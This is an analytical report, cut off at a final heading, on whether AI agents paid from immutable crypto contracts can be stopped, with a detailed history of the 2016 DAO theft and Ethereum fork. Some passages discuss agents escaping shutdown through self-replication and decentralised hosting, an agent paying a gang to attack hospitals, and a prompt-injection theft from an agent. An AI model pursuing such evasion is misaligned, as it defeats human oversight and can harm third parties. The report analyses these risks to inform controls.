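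The 2013 accident on Bitcoin shows that a network can act fast. A handful of developers and large miners could reunite it because a few miners held so much of the mining power. De Filippi and colleagues describe similar concentration among the validators of many proof-of-stake networks. But in 2013 nearly everyone wanted a single ledger and only had to agree on which one. Nobody was asking them to take money from an account whose owner had broken no rule in the code. A network could prepare for that kind of dispute by adopting an emergency procedure, though its users would then have to trust whoever could declare the emergency.

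The argument from social consensus shows that code alone cannot put a balance out of everyone's reach. If nearly all the people whose acceptance gives a ledger its value want to change a balance, and can tell which balance it is, they can change it. But they could do the same to any honest user's balance, and almost none of those users need to worry about a fork. Whether a particular agent would lose its money also depends on whom it has harmed, where the money has gone by the time people act, and whether enough of them would agree to act.

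## The case that the claim confuses the contract, the money and the agent

The first two positions disagree about whether a network's users would change its rules to reach an agent's money. According to a third position, people who want to stop the money would seldom need a rule change. "Immutable" correctly describes the code of some contracts. The mistake is to apply the word to things the code doesn't govern, such as the tokens in the contract, the agent's key and the computer that runs the agent.

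Even if nobody can change a contract's code, someone may still be able to control its funds, just as a bank can refuse to honour a cheque kept in a safe whose lock nobody can change. Inferring that nobody can control the funds would be valid only if the code alone decided what happened to them.

Suppose somebody publishes an immutable contract on Ethereum and deposits 1,000 ether and $1,000,000 of a company's stablecoin in it. Once a month, when someone sends a request, the contract pays 10 ether and $10,000 in stablecoin to an AI agent's account. The agent spends the money on a rented server and access to an AI model. If nobody interferes, the payments will last 100 months, a little over eight years. The arrangement has six layers, and different people have power over each.

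| Layer | Who could intervene | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's code | Nobody | Nothing |
| The stablecoin in the contract | The company that issues it | Block payments in it, freeze it or seize it |
| The network's rules | Most validators, or nearly all users | Block, freeze, seize or reverse |
| The agent's key | A wallet company, or anyone with a copy | Block the agent's own payments, or freeze or seize what it has received |
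| The agent's computer and AI model | The hosting firm, the operator or the model's provider | Shut the agent down |
| The places where the agent spends | Exchanges and sellers | Refuse to trade, which may leave the agent unable to pay for its server |

### The code and the two kinds of money

Even at the top of the table, immutability protects only the rules, not the balance. If the code has a flaw, an outsider can take the money while following the rules as written, like The DAO's attacker, and nobody can repair the flaw. AI may make such flaws easier to find. Allen and colleagues cite an AI system that designed exploits worth more than $4.6 million in a benchmark of smart contracts.

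Even if the code is flawless, the stablecoin's issuer can still block the payment. Ethereum's ledger records the 1,000 ether directly, but the stablecoin balance is an entry in another contract, which the issuer wrote. To pay the agent, the first contract has to call the issuer's contract, which lowers the first contract's balance by 10,000 and raises the agent's by the same amount. Marino and Juels note that stablecoin contracts let issuers put addresses on a deny list and freeze or confiscate their tokens. Once the paying contract's address is on that list, the issuer's contract rejects every transfer from it. The stablecoin is then frozen, although nobody has altered the paying contract or broken Ethereum's rules. Allen and colleagues confirm that Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known stablecoins, freeze tokens in response to sanctions.

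Immutability even makes it easier for the issuer to freeze the money. An agent with a million dollars of stablecoin in its own account could swap it for ether as soon as it suspected a freeze. The contract can't do this, because its code allows only a monthly payment of 10,000 dollars. The rest stays in the contract, where the issuer can freeze it.

The freeze could also block the ether payment. If the contract makes both payments in one transaction and its code requires both to succeed, a rejected stablecoin payment cancels the ether payment too. Nobody could correct the code, so the ether would be stuck until the issuer lifted the freeze. A more careful author would have written two separate payments, so that the agent would still receive 10 ether a month after losing its income in dollars.

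Ether has no issuer. If its owner keeps it in a well-written contract, outsiders can take or freeze it only by changing the network's rules, which on Ethereum requires the cooperation of a great many people. The same contract might be easier to stop on another network. Allen and colleagues repeat the complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and where a few companies run a network, they may be able to change its rules without the general agreement that Ethereum would require.

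### What a wallet gives an agent

People who build or promote agent wallets often describe them as a source of independence. Andirkopoulos and Marsh, in *Unleashing AI Agents*, imagine "self-sovereign AI agents" that trade for their owner, balance the household budget and choose the coffee beans. Ethereum.org's page *AI agents* lists "true asset ownership" among the network's advantages and states that agents fully own their digital assets.

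In a chapter on misconceptions and half-truths, Allen and colleagues dispute the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and survive on its own. They think this idea confuses two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following preprogrammed rules, which Allen and colleagues call *intelligence autonomy*. People who call a smart contract autonomous mean that it can withstand tampering, censorship and attempts to shut it down, which Allen and colleagues call *execution autonomy*.

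The contract in the example has a lot of execution autonomy but no intelligence autonomy. It pays the agent 10 ether a month whether the agent is looking for a cure for malaria or running a fraud. Allen and colleagues write that modern agents already have substantial intelligence autonomy, but an agent has little execution autonomy because whoever administers its server can shut it down. Calling the whole arrangement an unstoppable intelligent agent therefore combines a property of the contract with a property of the agent.

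A wallet supplies neither kind of autonomy, because it does not make the agent more intelligent or harder to switch off. Allen and colleagues say the agent instead gains *automation*, the ability to trade and pay without a person approving each step. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, advertised its Agentic Wallets in similar terms in February 2026, complaining that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A wallet can remove that wait, but a person who can waive approval can often require it again. Allen and colleagues also point out that automation does not require a blockchain, because software can make payments through ordinary financial companies.

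They accept a weaker version of the claim. A blockchain's payment system may have more execution autonomy than a bank's, because it can process an agent's transactions exactly like a person's. That would matter a great deal to an agent that every bank had turned away. But every other user of the network has the same benefit, and the payment system doesn't protect the agent's server.

*The Agent Economy* makes the stronger claim that blockchains enable "genuine agent autonomy". It gives three reasons, all about payments: anyone can take part, the parties can settle without trusting each other, and machines can make very small payments to one another. But its design also includes a decentralised supply of hardware and energy, which would be unnecessary if payments were enough to make agents autonomous.

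### Who has the agent's key

An agent with a wallet may not have the key. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a service in which the signing key exists as two shares. Both are needed to sign, and the agent never sees either. The user sets spending limits and lists the addresses that the agent may or may not pay. Circle checks every transfer against sanctions rules before it reaches the network, and blocks those that fail. It says that as the wallet provider it can't move the funds without the user's authorisation. However, Circle also issues USDC, the main currency of these wallets, and as the issuer it can freeze the same money.

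According to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*, Coinbase stores its agents' keys in sealed processors known as TEEs, but it does so to keep the keys away from the agents' own language models. The wallets also have spending limits, and Coinbase screens transactions and blocks the ones it considers high-risk.

Builders have good reason to restrict agents in this way. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent whose attacker slipped commands into its instructions and got it to send them about $100,000 in ether. Keeping the key from the model would not have prevented this, because the attacker only needed to make the agent order a payment. A low enough spending limit would have reduced the loss.

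*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) compares systems that connect agents to blockchains and finds such controls in nearly all the mature ones. It treats the choice of who keeps the key as a limit on how autonomous an agent can be. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the usual arrangement, in which whoever holds the key has complete control, "a poor fit for autonomous agents". It recommends giving agents delegated authority, with spending caps, human approval above a certain amount and a way to revoke the agent's permission in an emergency. These controls should keep working even if the software that directs the agent misbehaves.

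This is good evidence about how careful companies build agents, but other builders can leave out such controls, just as they can leave out kill switches. The argument about layers requires only that the key be separate from the contract and have its own weaknesses, so it doesn't depend on every agent having a spending limit.

In the example, a thief who copied the agent's key could empty the agent's account but could not withdraw the 1,000 ether from the contract. But the contract would keep paying that account every month, and nobody could change the code to pay a different one. A thief who was quick enough could therefore take each payment until the money ran out. A court that obtained the key could seize most of the fund the same way over eight years, without asking anybody to fork Ethereum.

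### Where the agent runs and where it spends

*VET Your Agent (2025)* proposes a minimum test for an agent's independence. If the operator of the host machine can override or impersonate the agent, its autonomy is "nominal rather than real". Several platforms that offer autonomous agents, including FetchAI and SingularityNET, fail this test because their users have to trust the operator. The paper's proposed remedy would let outsiders check that an action came from the agent and not from its host. That would expose a host that impersonated the agent, but the host could still turn the machine off.

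Suppose the hosting firm switches off the example's agent after three monthly payments, when the contract still holds 970 ether, and no other copy of the agent is running. If the contract accepts the monthly payment request only from the agent, the payments stop and the remaining ether is stuck in the contract. If anyone may send the request, the payments can continue, although few people would pay a transaction fee to send money to an agent that no longer runs. The contract's author could have offered a small reward to whoever sends the request, in which case strangers would probably write software to collect the rewards. Nearly all the ether would then end up in the agent's account, where nobody could spend it without the key. Anyone who had kept a backup of the agent and its key could restart the agent with access to that ether.

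Defenders of the claim can reply that an agent need not have a single host. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and the Oasis network that lets developers run agents on a decentralised network of TEEs. No single hosting firm could then shut the agent down. Its developer would still have to trust the makers of the processors because, according to Allen and colleagues, a TEE is secure only if the maker built it as promised and kept no copy of its private key. And if the agent rents its AI model from a company, that company can cut off the agent's access to the model wherever the rest of the software runs.

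An agent might also copy itself to new machines without a developer's help. Allen and colleagues cite research in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same computer. They contrast this with RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests in which models could do many of the tasks needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole sequence, partly because they had trouble with identity checks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to what an agent could do now. Identity checks are a separate obstacle because they depend on how strict server companies are, though a more capable model might find a company that doesn't require them.

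Exchanges and sellers have a more indirect kind of power. Allen and colleagues trace the regulators' focus on exchanges to 2013, when FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, distinguished businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency from its ordinary users. An exchange that refuses to deal with the agent doesn't block, freeze or reverse anything on Ethereum, and the agent still receives its 10 ether a month. But if the agent can't swap its ether and its hosting firm accepts only dollars, it can't pay for its server and will shut down with ether still in its account. This would happen only if everyone who could sell the agent computing for ether, or swap its ether, refused.

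### When the contract outlives the agent

One reply to these arguments is that stopping one layer may not stop the harm. Marino and Juels describe a pyramid scheme that outlives the agent that wrote it, and they warn of a "long tail" of harm that is hard to reverse.

Whether they are right depends on who receives the money. In the example, the payments go to the agent. Once the agent is off and nobody else has its key, the contract can only move ether into an account that nobody uses, where the funds are still out of reach but do no harm.

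Suppose instead that the agent wrote the contract before anyone switched it off, and that the payments go to a gang it hired to break into hospitals' computers. The gang has its own key and a good reason to send the request every month, so switching off the agent doesn't stop the payments. The issuer can freeze the million dollars in stablecoin, but the gang still gets 10 ether a month. The police could arrest its members, and exchanges could refuse to change their ether into ordinary money. If the gang lives where the police can't reach it and has found somewhere to spend ether, neither measure will help, and Marino and Juels's reply succeeds.

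The reply would be weaker if the contract paid the gang only after a successful attack, because the contract would then need an oracle to confirm the attack, and the oracle's operators could refuse. The reply would also fail if the agent had to approve each payment, or if the whole fund were in a stablecoin and the issuer acted before the gang had been paid. It therefore defends a narrower claim than the one about AI agents and their money, namely that ether is hard to stop when it is in a flawless contract that pays somebody else and needs nothing further from the agent.

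Precautions could make even this case less serious. Allen and colleagues argue that by the time an agent has a bad reputation, the harm has already happened, so they suggest setting spending caps beforehand, along with automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it starts to spend unusually fast. An agent with a cap of 10 ether a day would need 100 days to put 1,000 ether into the gang's contract, and somebody might notice in that time. But a cap can't recover ether that is already in the contract. Ethereum's users would have to change the network's rules to do that, as they did in 2016.

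## The DAO theft and the 2016 fork, step by step

In 2016 Ethereum's users took ether out of a contract whose code nobody could change, and they left the code as it was. The DAO's rules, particularly those for leaving the fund, gave them time to do this.

### What The DAO's code allowed

Slock.it, a company that hoped to develop smart locks with the fund's money, wrote the code and opened the token sale on 30 April 2016. For 28 days anyone could buy voting tokens with ether. According to DAO Wiki, 100 tokens cost 1 ether for the first 14 days, and the price then rose in steps to 1.5 ether. The contract kept the basic price in the main fund and put the surcharge into a side account named extraBalance.

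*Will ETH Survive?* (Shin, 2022) reports that the sale brought in just under 15% of all the ether then in existence. The exact sum is uncertain. *Revisiting "The DAO"*, research by the exchange BitMEX, puts it at about 11.5 million ether, while Junion gives 12.7 million. The network moved roughly 12 million in July, so the true figure is probably between the two.

The contract's source code is on Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum's ledger. To spend money, a member proposed a payment and the others debated it for at least two weeks. The contract then paid if members had voted with enough of the tokens, between 20% and 53% depending on the sum, and most of those tokens were voted in favor. Members could propose payments only to addresses on an approved list controlled by a small group of curators. The curators could therefore veto the fund's ordinary spending, even though it advertised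 its "unstoppable code". BitMEX names eleven curators, including Buterin, and one of the eleven resigned before the theft.

The curators could not veto a member's departure, because the right to leave was meant to protect a minority from everyone else, including the curators. To leave, a member had to propose a split, wait a week, and then call a function named splitDAO. The function created a new fund with the same code as The DAO, known as a child DAO, and sent the member's share of the ether there rather than directly to the member.

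The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer thought this arrangement was a warning sign before he looked at the code. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues published a call for a moratorium on the fund about three weeks before the theft.

### The flaw in splitDAO

Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to the order in which splitDAO did its work. Without its safety checks, the function comes down to this:

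```
splitDAO(member):
    share = tokens[member] × fund_at_split ÷ all_tokens_at_split
    send share to the child DAO
    pay member any reward due
    tokens[member] = 0
```

The weak point is the reward payment, which The DAO's programmers had added as a courtesy, with the comment "be nice, and get his rewards". On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can also start that contract's program, even if the payment is zero. A member that is itself a contract can therefore call splitDAO again before the earlier call reaches the line that cancels its tokens.

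Suppose the fund has 1,000 ether and 100,000 tokens, and an attacker's contract owns 1,000 of the tokens, so its fair share is 10 ether. The attacker's contract calls splitDAO, which sends 10 ether to the child DAO and then makes the reward payment. The payment triggers the attacker's contract, which calls splitDAO again. The DAO's records still show the attacker holding 1,000 tokens, so another 10 ether leaves the fund. The share stays at 10 ether as the fund shrinks, because The DAO calculates it from totals it stored at the start of the split.

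Ethereum limited how deeply calls could nest, and Daian estimates that the attacker could take about 30 times the fair share in each round. In the example, 30 passes move 300 ether. The unfinished calls then reach their last line and set the attacker's tokens to zero, which should have ended the theft. But the attacker moved the tokens to a second account just before this happened, so the contract cancelled the tokens of an account that no longer had any. The second account could then send the tokens back for another round. Three rounds would take 900 of the 1,000 ether.

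Slock.it knew about this type of flaw. On 12 June its spokesman Stephan Tual published a post whose title began "No DAO funds at risk" (cited in Gerard's notes). Slock.it had corrected the reward function in a planned version 1.1 to update its records before paying. Nobody could add the correction to the contract already running, and Daian found that it would not have been enough, because splitDAO still cancelled the tokens too late.

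The DAO had a way to move all its ether to a new contract. The curators had to approve the new address, the members had to debate the move for at least two weeks, and at least 53% of the tokens normally had to take part in the vote. The theft began five days after Tual's post.

The attacker had opened a split proposal titled "Lonely, so Lonely", waited out the week, and started draining the fund on 17 June. According to Junion, the attack took about 30% of the ether in six hours and then stopped for reasons nobody has established. An open letter quoted in Morris (2016) gives the sum as 3,641,694 ether. Finextra reported that the price of ether fell from $21 to $15 within hours, so the same coins were worth about $76 million before the news and $55 million after it. This probably explains why accounts of the theft give such different dollar values.

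The letter's writer said they were the attacker and had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. Junion notes that the letter's signature was invalid, so anyone could have written it. Whoever wrote it, the argument is the same: if the code was the whole agreement between the members, the attacker had kept to it.

### Why the attacker could not spend the ether

The stolen ether was in a child DAO, which had the same rules as its parent, so the attacker had to go through the fund's slow withdrawal procedure.

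The ether was locked for 27 days, although some sources say 28. The contract defines a constant, splitExecutionPeriod, as 27 days. When splitDAO creates a child DAO, it sets the child's opening period to end 27 days later, and the child rejects every proposal until then. Buterin (2016) also gave about 27 days in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, a notice he posted on the day of the theft. The 28-day figure probably comes from The DAO's token sale, which lasted 28 days.

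His notice was too pessimistic in giving 27 days as the earliest the attacker could withdraw. On day 27, 14 July, the attacker could only propose a payment. The child DAO then required two weeks of debate, even if the attacker was its only member, so the earliest possible payment was on 28 July, 41 days after the theft. A second split needed only one week of debate, but it would have put the ether into another child DAO with another 27-day wait. Monahan gave the same delays in a guide for The DAO's members, for an honest person who wanted to cash out. With the week before the split, they came to at least 48 days.

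The fork took place on 20 July, six days after the attacker could have proposed a payment and eight days before the child DAO could have made one. Sirer had disliked the fund partly because its members could not get their money out quickly, and the thief was delayed for the same reason.

### A rescue that used the same flaw

About 70% of the ether was still in The DAO after the attack stopped, and anyone who understood the flaw could take it. A group of developers decided to take it first and give it back. They named themselves the Robin Hood group, and the members who spoke publicly were Alex Van de Sande, Griff Green and Lefteris Karapetsas. People usually call such hackers white hats.

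They had no time to start their own split and wait a week, so they looked for one someone else had already proposed. Van de Sande was preparing to join a suitable split on the day of the theft when his internet connection in Rio de Janeiro failed, and the split closed before he could reconnect. Four days later, other people began to copy the attack, and the group joined a different split. Large holders lent or gave the group 6 million tokens, Junion says, because each pass moved more ether if the group had a bigger share.

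Under the contract's formula, each pass moved roughly 40,000 ether, because the fund had about 8 million ether left and 6 million tokens were about half a percent of the total. At that rate, fewer than 200 passes would have moved the 7.2 million ether that Junion attributes to the group. BitMEX gives a larger figure of about 8.1 million, spread over several child DAOs.

This rescue required no change to Ethereum's rules. The rescuers called the same function in the same way as the thief, so the contract could not distinguish between them. Token holders had to trust the rescuers to return the money.

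The rescued ether was not safe either, because it now sat in child DAOs with the same flaw and the same 27-day wait. Hacking, Distributed (2016), a blog by Cornell researchers, reported that the attacker had also joined other investors' splits and so could drain their child DAOs too. The white hats could do the same to the attacker if they got into the attacker's child DAO. BitMEX describes how each side might then have kept draining the other's fund into a new one, starting another wait each time, with neither able to spend the ether until the other gave up. Either side could have automated this with a simple script.

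The group prepared for this. CoinDesk (2016) reported that on 4 July Karapetsas published two proposals that would set up such a duel if Ethereum's users rejected a fork. The plan might not have recovered anything, but it might have kept the ether out of the attacker's hands for as long as the group continued the duel.

### The votes

Developers abandoned an earlier plan to freeze the ether with a soft fork after finding a flaw in it, which *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) describes. That left the hard fork, which had to be ready before 28 July.

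On 15 July the Ethereum Foundation's Jeffrey Wilcke published the specification. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one", and that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make it. The Foundation would instead consult carbonvote, a website where people voted with their ether, one vote per coin. The result would decide whether Geth, the node program Wilcke's team maintained, supported the fork by default.

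Carbonvote's final count for this purpose was due at block 1,894,000. Ethereum was then producing about 6,000 blocks a day, so voters had about a day after Wilcke's post. Junion puts the result at 87% in favour. Turnout was very low, as Walch noted in criticising the developers, and votes were weighted by the number of coins held. The result is therefore weak evidence of what most users wanted, although it does show that few large holders felt strongly enough to vote against.

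The vote was not binding. Users who disagreed could start the new version of Geth with an option that rejected the fork, and miners could choose which ledger to extend. According to Buterin, about 85% of miners were mining on the new ledger on 20 July. Reijers and colleagues give a similar figure of 89%.

Some of this support was reluctant. In one mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the income, 65% of those who voted opposed the fork. The pool's operators joined the fork anyway because all the other large pools were going to, and they did not want to use their members' computing power on a ledger that would probably be worthless. Miners who expected the others to switch had a reason to switch too, whatever they thought of the fork, so the 85% reflects which ledger miners expected to win as well as which one they preferred.

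Fortune (2016) reported that critics were already voicing the same suspicion of self-interest as Gerard in 2016. As some evidence against this, the policy analyst Emily Lemmerman notes that Buterin had 1,500 ether in The DAO, less than 0.3% of what he owned, and that most of Ethereum's developers had none. But her figures imply that Buterin owned more than 500,000 ether. The fall in price on the day of the theft would have cost him about $3 million on paper, a hundred times what he had in the fund. Leading figures could therefore have had a large financial interest in how the crisis ended even if they owned no DAO tokens.

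### What the software did at block 1,920,000

Developers had first considered replacing the code of The DAO and its children with a simple program that paid refunds, according to DAO Wiki. The final version was simpler. It left all the code alone and moved the ether:

```
at the start of block 1,920,000:
    for each account on the list:
        move its whole ether balance to the refund contract
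```

The list, which Detrio reproduces in full, has 116 entries, made up of The DAO, the child DAOs, and the extraBalance account of each. It includes the attacker's child DAO, at the address Buterin had published on 17 June, and the software treated it like the other entries.

The refund contract was already in place. It let token holders exchange their DAO tokens for ether at a rate of 100 tokens to 1 ether. It paid whoever held the tokens at the time of the exchange, so if an investor had panicked and sold in June, the refund went to the buyer.

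The main refund contract held more ether than it owed to token holders, partly because of the surcharges in extraBalance. Wilcke wrote that the curators would distribute this surplus to cover the unusual cases. The contract's code, as printed by Detrio, let the curators' account withdraw only the amount above what the remaining token holders were due. This contradicts BitMEX's statement that the owners of the refund contracts could withdraw everything at any time.

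The fork also briefly took ether from members who had left The DAO honestly through a split, because their child DAOs were on the list along with the thief's. These members had given up their tokens when they split, so they had nothing to exchange at the refund contract and had to rely on the curators to return their ether.

The refund worked quickly for everyone else. Buterin reported on the day of the fork that the contract had already paid out about 4.5 million ether. Holders had claimed 97% of the money by November 2017, according to BitMEX.

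The network did not discard blocks to achieve this, though many people believe it did. Finextra reported in June 2016 that a hard fork would "set the clock back" to a date before the attack, and Singh and Chopra later made the same mistake. Buterin promised "NO ROLLBACK" in his notice of 17 June, but he was describing the soft fork, so the notice doesn't show what happened in July.

The block numbers show that the fork moved the ether without rolling back the chain. On the day of the theft, Buterin proposed a rule to start at block 1,760,000, so the theft happened before that block. The refund contract dates from block 1,883,496, in July. Returning the network to a point before the theft would have erased that contract and nearly five weeks of everybody's payments. Instead, block 1,920,000 followed block 1,919,999 as normal, and the software added only the transfer at the start of block 1,920,000.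 The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, part of the current specification, still describes the change as a transfer of ether from a list of accounts.

Lemmerman makes a different mistake when she writes that the fork changed The DAO's code. Hacking, Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016) explains that the refund contract took over the ether and left the old contract intact. The old contract had to stay intact because the refund contract used its records to look up how many tokens each person had. Etherscan still lists thousands of accounts with DAO tokens. The old contract was as immutable after the fork as before, but it no longer held the ether.

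### The ledger that kept the theft

Nodes that rejected the new software kept the old balances, and enough miners joined them to keep their chain, Ethereum Classic, going. The new rules required the first ten blocks after the fork to carry the label "dao-hard-fork" so that the two groups would stay apart. On 23 July the exchange Poloniex began trading Ethereum Classic's coin, ETC.

Buterin warned in his announcement that a transaction on one ledger could be repeated on the other, because the same key now controlled coins on both. If Carol paid a shop 5 ether on the new ledger, someone could copy her signed transaction to the old one, where it was also valid, and she would pay 5 ETC there as well.

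On Ethereum Classic, the chain without the fork, the white hats still had about 70% of the fund. BitMEX says they could have kept fighting over the other 30% but chose not to. After their child DAOs opened in August, the white hats tried to sell about 3 million ETC with the help of Bity, a Swiss exchange, without telling the token holders. Poloniex froze 2.3 million of the coins. Two days later, the white hats announced they would return ETC to the token holders instead, and by November 2017 the holders had collected about 7 million ETC.

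So on the old ledger, the victims got most of their money back without any change to the rules. On Ethereum, the fork also recovered the 3.6 million ether the attacker had taken and ended the risk that someone would drain the rest again.

The attacker moved the coins out of the child DAO on 6 September, then gave 1,000 ETC to a fund for Ethereum Classic's developers. From October to December, the attacker passed about 300,000 ETC through many accounts. BitMEX put the attacker's remaining balance in November 2017 at 3.36 million ETC in the text of its article, but at 3.64 million in a table. The lower figure is more likely, because 3.64 million is about what the attacker originally stole.

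Shin later traced some of the money with the help of Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain payments. According to the summary of her findings in Stockhead's *Journalist Laura Shin says she knows who is behind infamous 2016 crypto hack*, the attacker exchanged ETC for bitcoin, put it through a mixer, and sent it through four exchanges into Grin, a privacy-focused currency. The man Shin identified as the attacker denies it.

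The attacker's coins were worth a good deal at first, but the fork eventually took away nearly all of what they might have been worth. Soon after trading began, one ETC cost about a third as much as one ether. By November 2017, ETC was at $18.30 and ether at $368, a ratio of 5%. The attacker's 3.36 million ETC would then have fetched about $60 million at most, while the same number of ether would have been worth over $1.2 billion. Sirer, who has built other blockchains since the fork, wrote in April 2026 that the whole of Ethereum Classic was worth "far less than 1%" of Ethereum.

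### The five claims on two ledgers

Both ledgers record the theft and differ only afterwards, so we can check the five meanings of "unstoppable" from the start of the report on each. The fifth meaning was about an AI agent, but here we apply it to the attacker.

| Claim | Ethereum | Ethereum Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can block a payment | Untested, since developers abandoned the soft fork | Untested |
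| Nobody can freeze a balance | False: The DAO's rules held the stolen ether until the fork | False for at least 41 days, then true of the attacker's coins |
| Nobody can seize a balance | False: the white hats took most of the fund, and the fork took everything | False of The DAO, true of the attacker |
| Nobody can reverse a past payment | True: the theft is still on the ledger | True |
| Nobody can shut down whoever gives the orders | Nobody stopped the attacker, who had no ether left to move | Nobody stopped the attacker, who went on moving coins |

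The freeze was largely luck. Slock.it had written the waiting period to make splits orderly, and it applied to the stolen ether only because the flaw was in the function for splitting. If the flaw had been in a function that paid an ordinary account, the attacker could have moved the ether to an exchange on the first day, and other people would have owned it by July.

The two seizures on Ethereum also had different requirements. In June, a handful of white hats used some borrowed tokens to take about 8 million ether, which was possible only because The DAO's code was faulty. The July fork would have worked even against a contract without a flaw, because it moved the balances directly, without using The DAO's code. But it required new software, a month of argument, and the cooperation of most of the network.

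## What made the fork possible, and why later requests were refused

Ethereum's users have not repeated the 2016 rescue, although people have asked them to. In 2017 a deleted contract locked about 514,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and in 2025 thieves took about 400,000 ether from the exchange Bybit. Neither loss led to a fork. Comparing these cases with The DAO helps show which of the conditions in 2016 were necessary for a fork and which were incidental.

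### Seven circumstances of the 2016 fork

1. The attacker could not move the money for weeks. The child DAO's rules held it for at least 41 days. On 28 June, when the flaw in the soft fork came to light, Hacking, Distributed calculated that the attacker could not even begin a withdrawal for another 17 days, so developers had time to start again with a hard fork.
2. The ether was in accounts that people had identified. Developers fixed the list of accounts at block 1,880,000, as Detrio records, and the software emptied them 40,000 blocks later. At about 6,000 blocks a day, the attacker would have had nearly a week to make the list useless by moving the ether, if The DAO's rules had allowed it.
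3. A large share of all ether was at stake. Sirer recalls that the attacker had 5% of it and that another 10% was at risk. Baronchelli also gives a total of about 15%, which implies that roughly 80 million ether existed. DSHR's Blog's *Forking Ethereum* (2022) puts The DAO's share at 10%, which is probably too low.
4. Most people agreed that it was a theft, and The DAO's records showed whom to repay. There was some dissent. Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, objected that nobody had attacked Ethereum itself, only a program running on it.
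5. The community was small, and many of its members trusted the same few experts. Sirer celebrated the fork over a bottle of champagne with Buterin and with Juels, who later co-wrote the warning about AI agents. Some leading figures also had money in The DAO.
6. Few other contracts depended on the ether. Ethereum was about a year old and had hardly any of the lending and trading contracts that people use now.
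7. The edit took almost nothing from bystanders. Baronchelli notes that nobody had spent any of the stolen ether, so nobody had accepted it in good faith. Members who had left The DAO honestly did lose access to their ether for a time.

The size of the theft gave people with no DAO tokens a reason to care. Ethereum's developers already planned to switch to proof of stake, and Baronchelli points out that someone with 5% of all ether would have become extremely influential under that system.

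People disagreed at the time about how hard the leaders pushed for the fork. According to IBTimes' *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, Buterin said before the fork that the Ethereum Foundation had taken no position, and that developers inside and outside it were writing the software in case users wanted it. Todd described pressure to fork from the developers and from Buterin. He reproduced a message posted from Slock.it's account on the day of the theft, asking who was organising the opposition.

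Both accounts could be true. An organisation can stay officially neutral while its staff prepare one option, and users with a day to vote had little to guide them except what the experts seemed to want. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would put its resources into the new ledger.

Several items on the list have the same cause. Because of the waiting period in The DAO's code, the attacker couldn't move the money, it stayed in known accounts and nobody had bought any of it. One case therefore can't show which circumstances mattered.

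### Parity: a rescue with no deadline

Parity made one of Ethereum's main node programs and also a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when enough of its owners sign. Each customer's wallet was a contract that held ether but had almost no code of its own. It passed its instructions to a shared contract, called a library, which had the code for checking the owners' approval and making payments.

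The library was itself a contract at an ordinary address, and nobody had registered as its owner. In November 2017 a pseudonymous user named Devops199 registered as the owner and then used the owner's power to delete it. After that, 587 wallets passed their instructions to an empty address. The ether was still in the wallets, and the people who owned them still had their keys but could no longer make a payment.

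CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* puts the frozen amount at 513,774.16 ether. It was worth about $150 million when the library disappeared and over $320 million five months later, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999*. OpenZeppelin reported that more than 300,000 ether belonged to the team behind the Web3 Foundation. Writers still disagree about whether Devops199 acted maliciously or by mistake, but nobody obtained the ether.

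In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, a developer at Parity, published *EIP-999*, a proposal to put a corrected copy of the library at the empty address. This was a smaller edit than the one in 2016 because it would not have moved ether between accounts. There was also no need to act before a thief could withdraw the funds. The developer Nick Johnson told CoinDesk that he favoured a rescue if it cost little compared with the sum recovered, the funds clearly belonged to a particular owner and they were definitely locked. He thought Parity's case met all three conditions.

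Most voters in an informal poll disagreed with him. Bitcoin Magazine counts 330 votes against the proposal, 300 for it and 9 neutral. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* reports 55% against, 39.4% for and 5.6% neutral. These percentages do not match the head count, so they are probably weighted by how much ether each voter held.

Bitcoin Magazine also says that the voters were the owners of the frozen wallets. This is hard to believe, because the Web3 Foundation's team had more than half of the frozen ether and would presumably have won a weighted vote among the owners.

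The objections in the discussion of *EIP-999* were mostly about future cases. One participant compared such proposals to court cases, because each sets a precedent. Others asked why Parity's customers should come before everyone else with stuck ether. Schoedon, writing as 5chdn (2017), had acknowledged such claims in *Contract revival EIP specification drafts*, which mentioned more than 3,500 ether stuck elsewhere. Several people worried about bribery, because a company that stood to recover hundreds of millions of dollars could afford to pay for support, and even if Parity was honest, the next claimant might not be.

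Another proposal, EIP-867, would have avoided some of the favouritism by creating a standard procedure for anyone who wanted lost funds back. But its opponents said rescues should be rare exceptions, while opponents of EIP-999 said everyone should have the same chance. A forum participant sorted people into four groups: those who rejected both proposals, those who would accept either, those who would accept only the general procedure, and those who would accept only the single exception.

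A community divided like this can refuse every rescue even if most of its members want one. Suppose that, out of 100 members, 40 reject both proposals, 25 want only the procedure, 25 want only the exception and 10 would accept either. Sixty members favour some kind of rescue, but each proposal gets only 35 votes.

Parity then promised not to split the network over the matter. Alex Van de Sande, who had helped rescue The DAO's ether in 2016, told Bitcoin Magazine that the proposal would inevitably have produced two lasting ledgers, because both sides had enough supporters. He thought the DAO fork "was the last of its kind".

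### Bybit: a thief who could move at once

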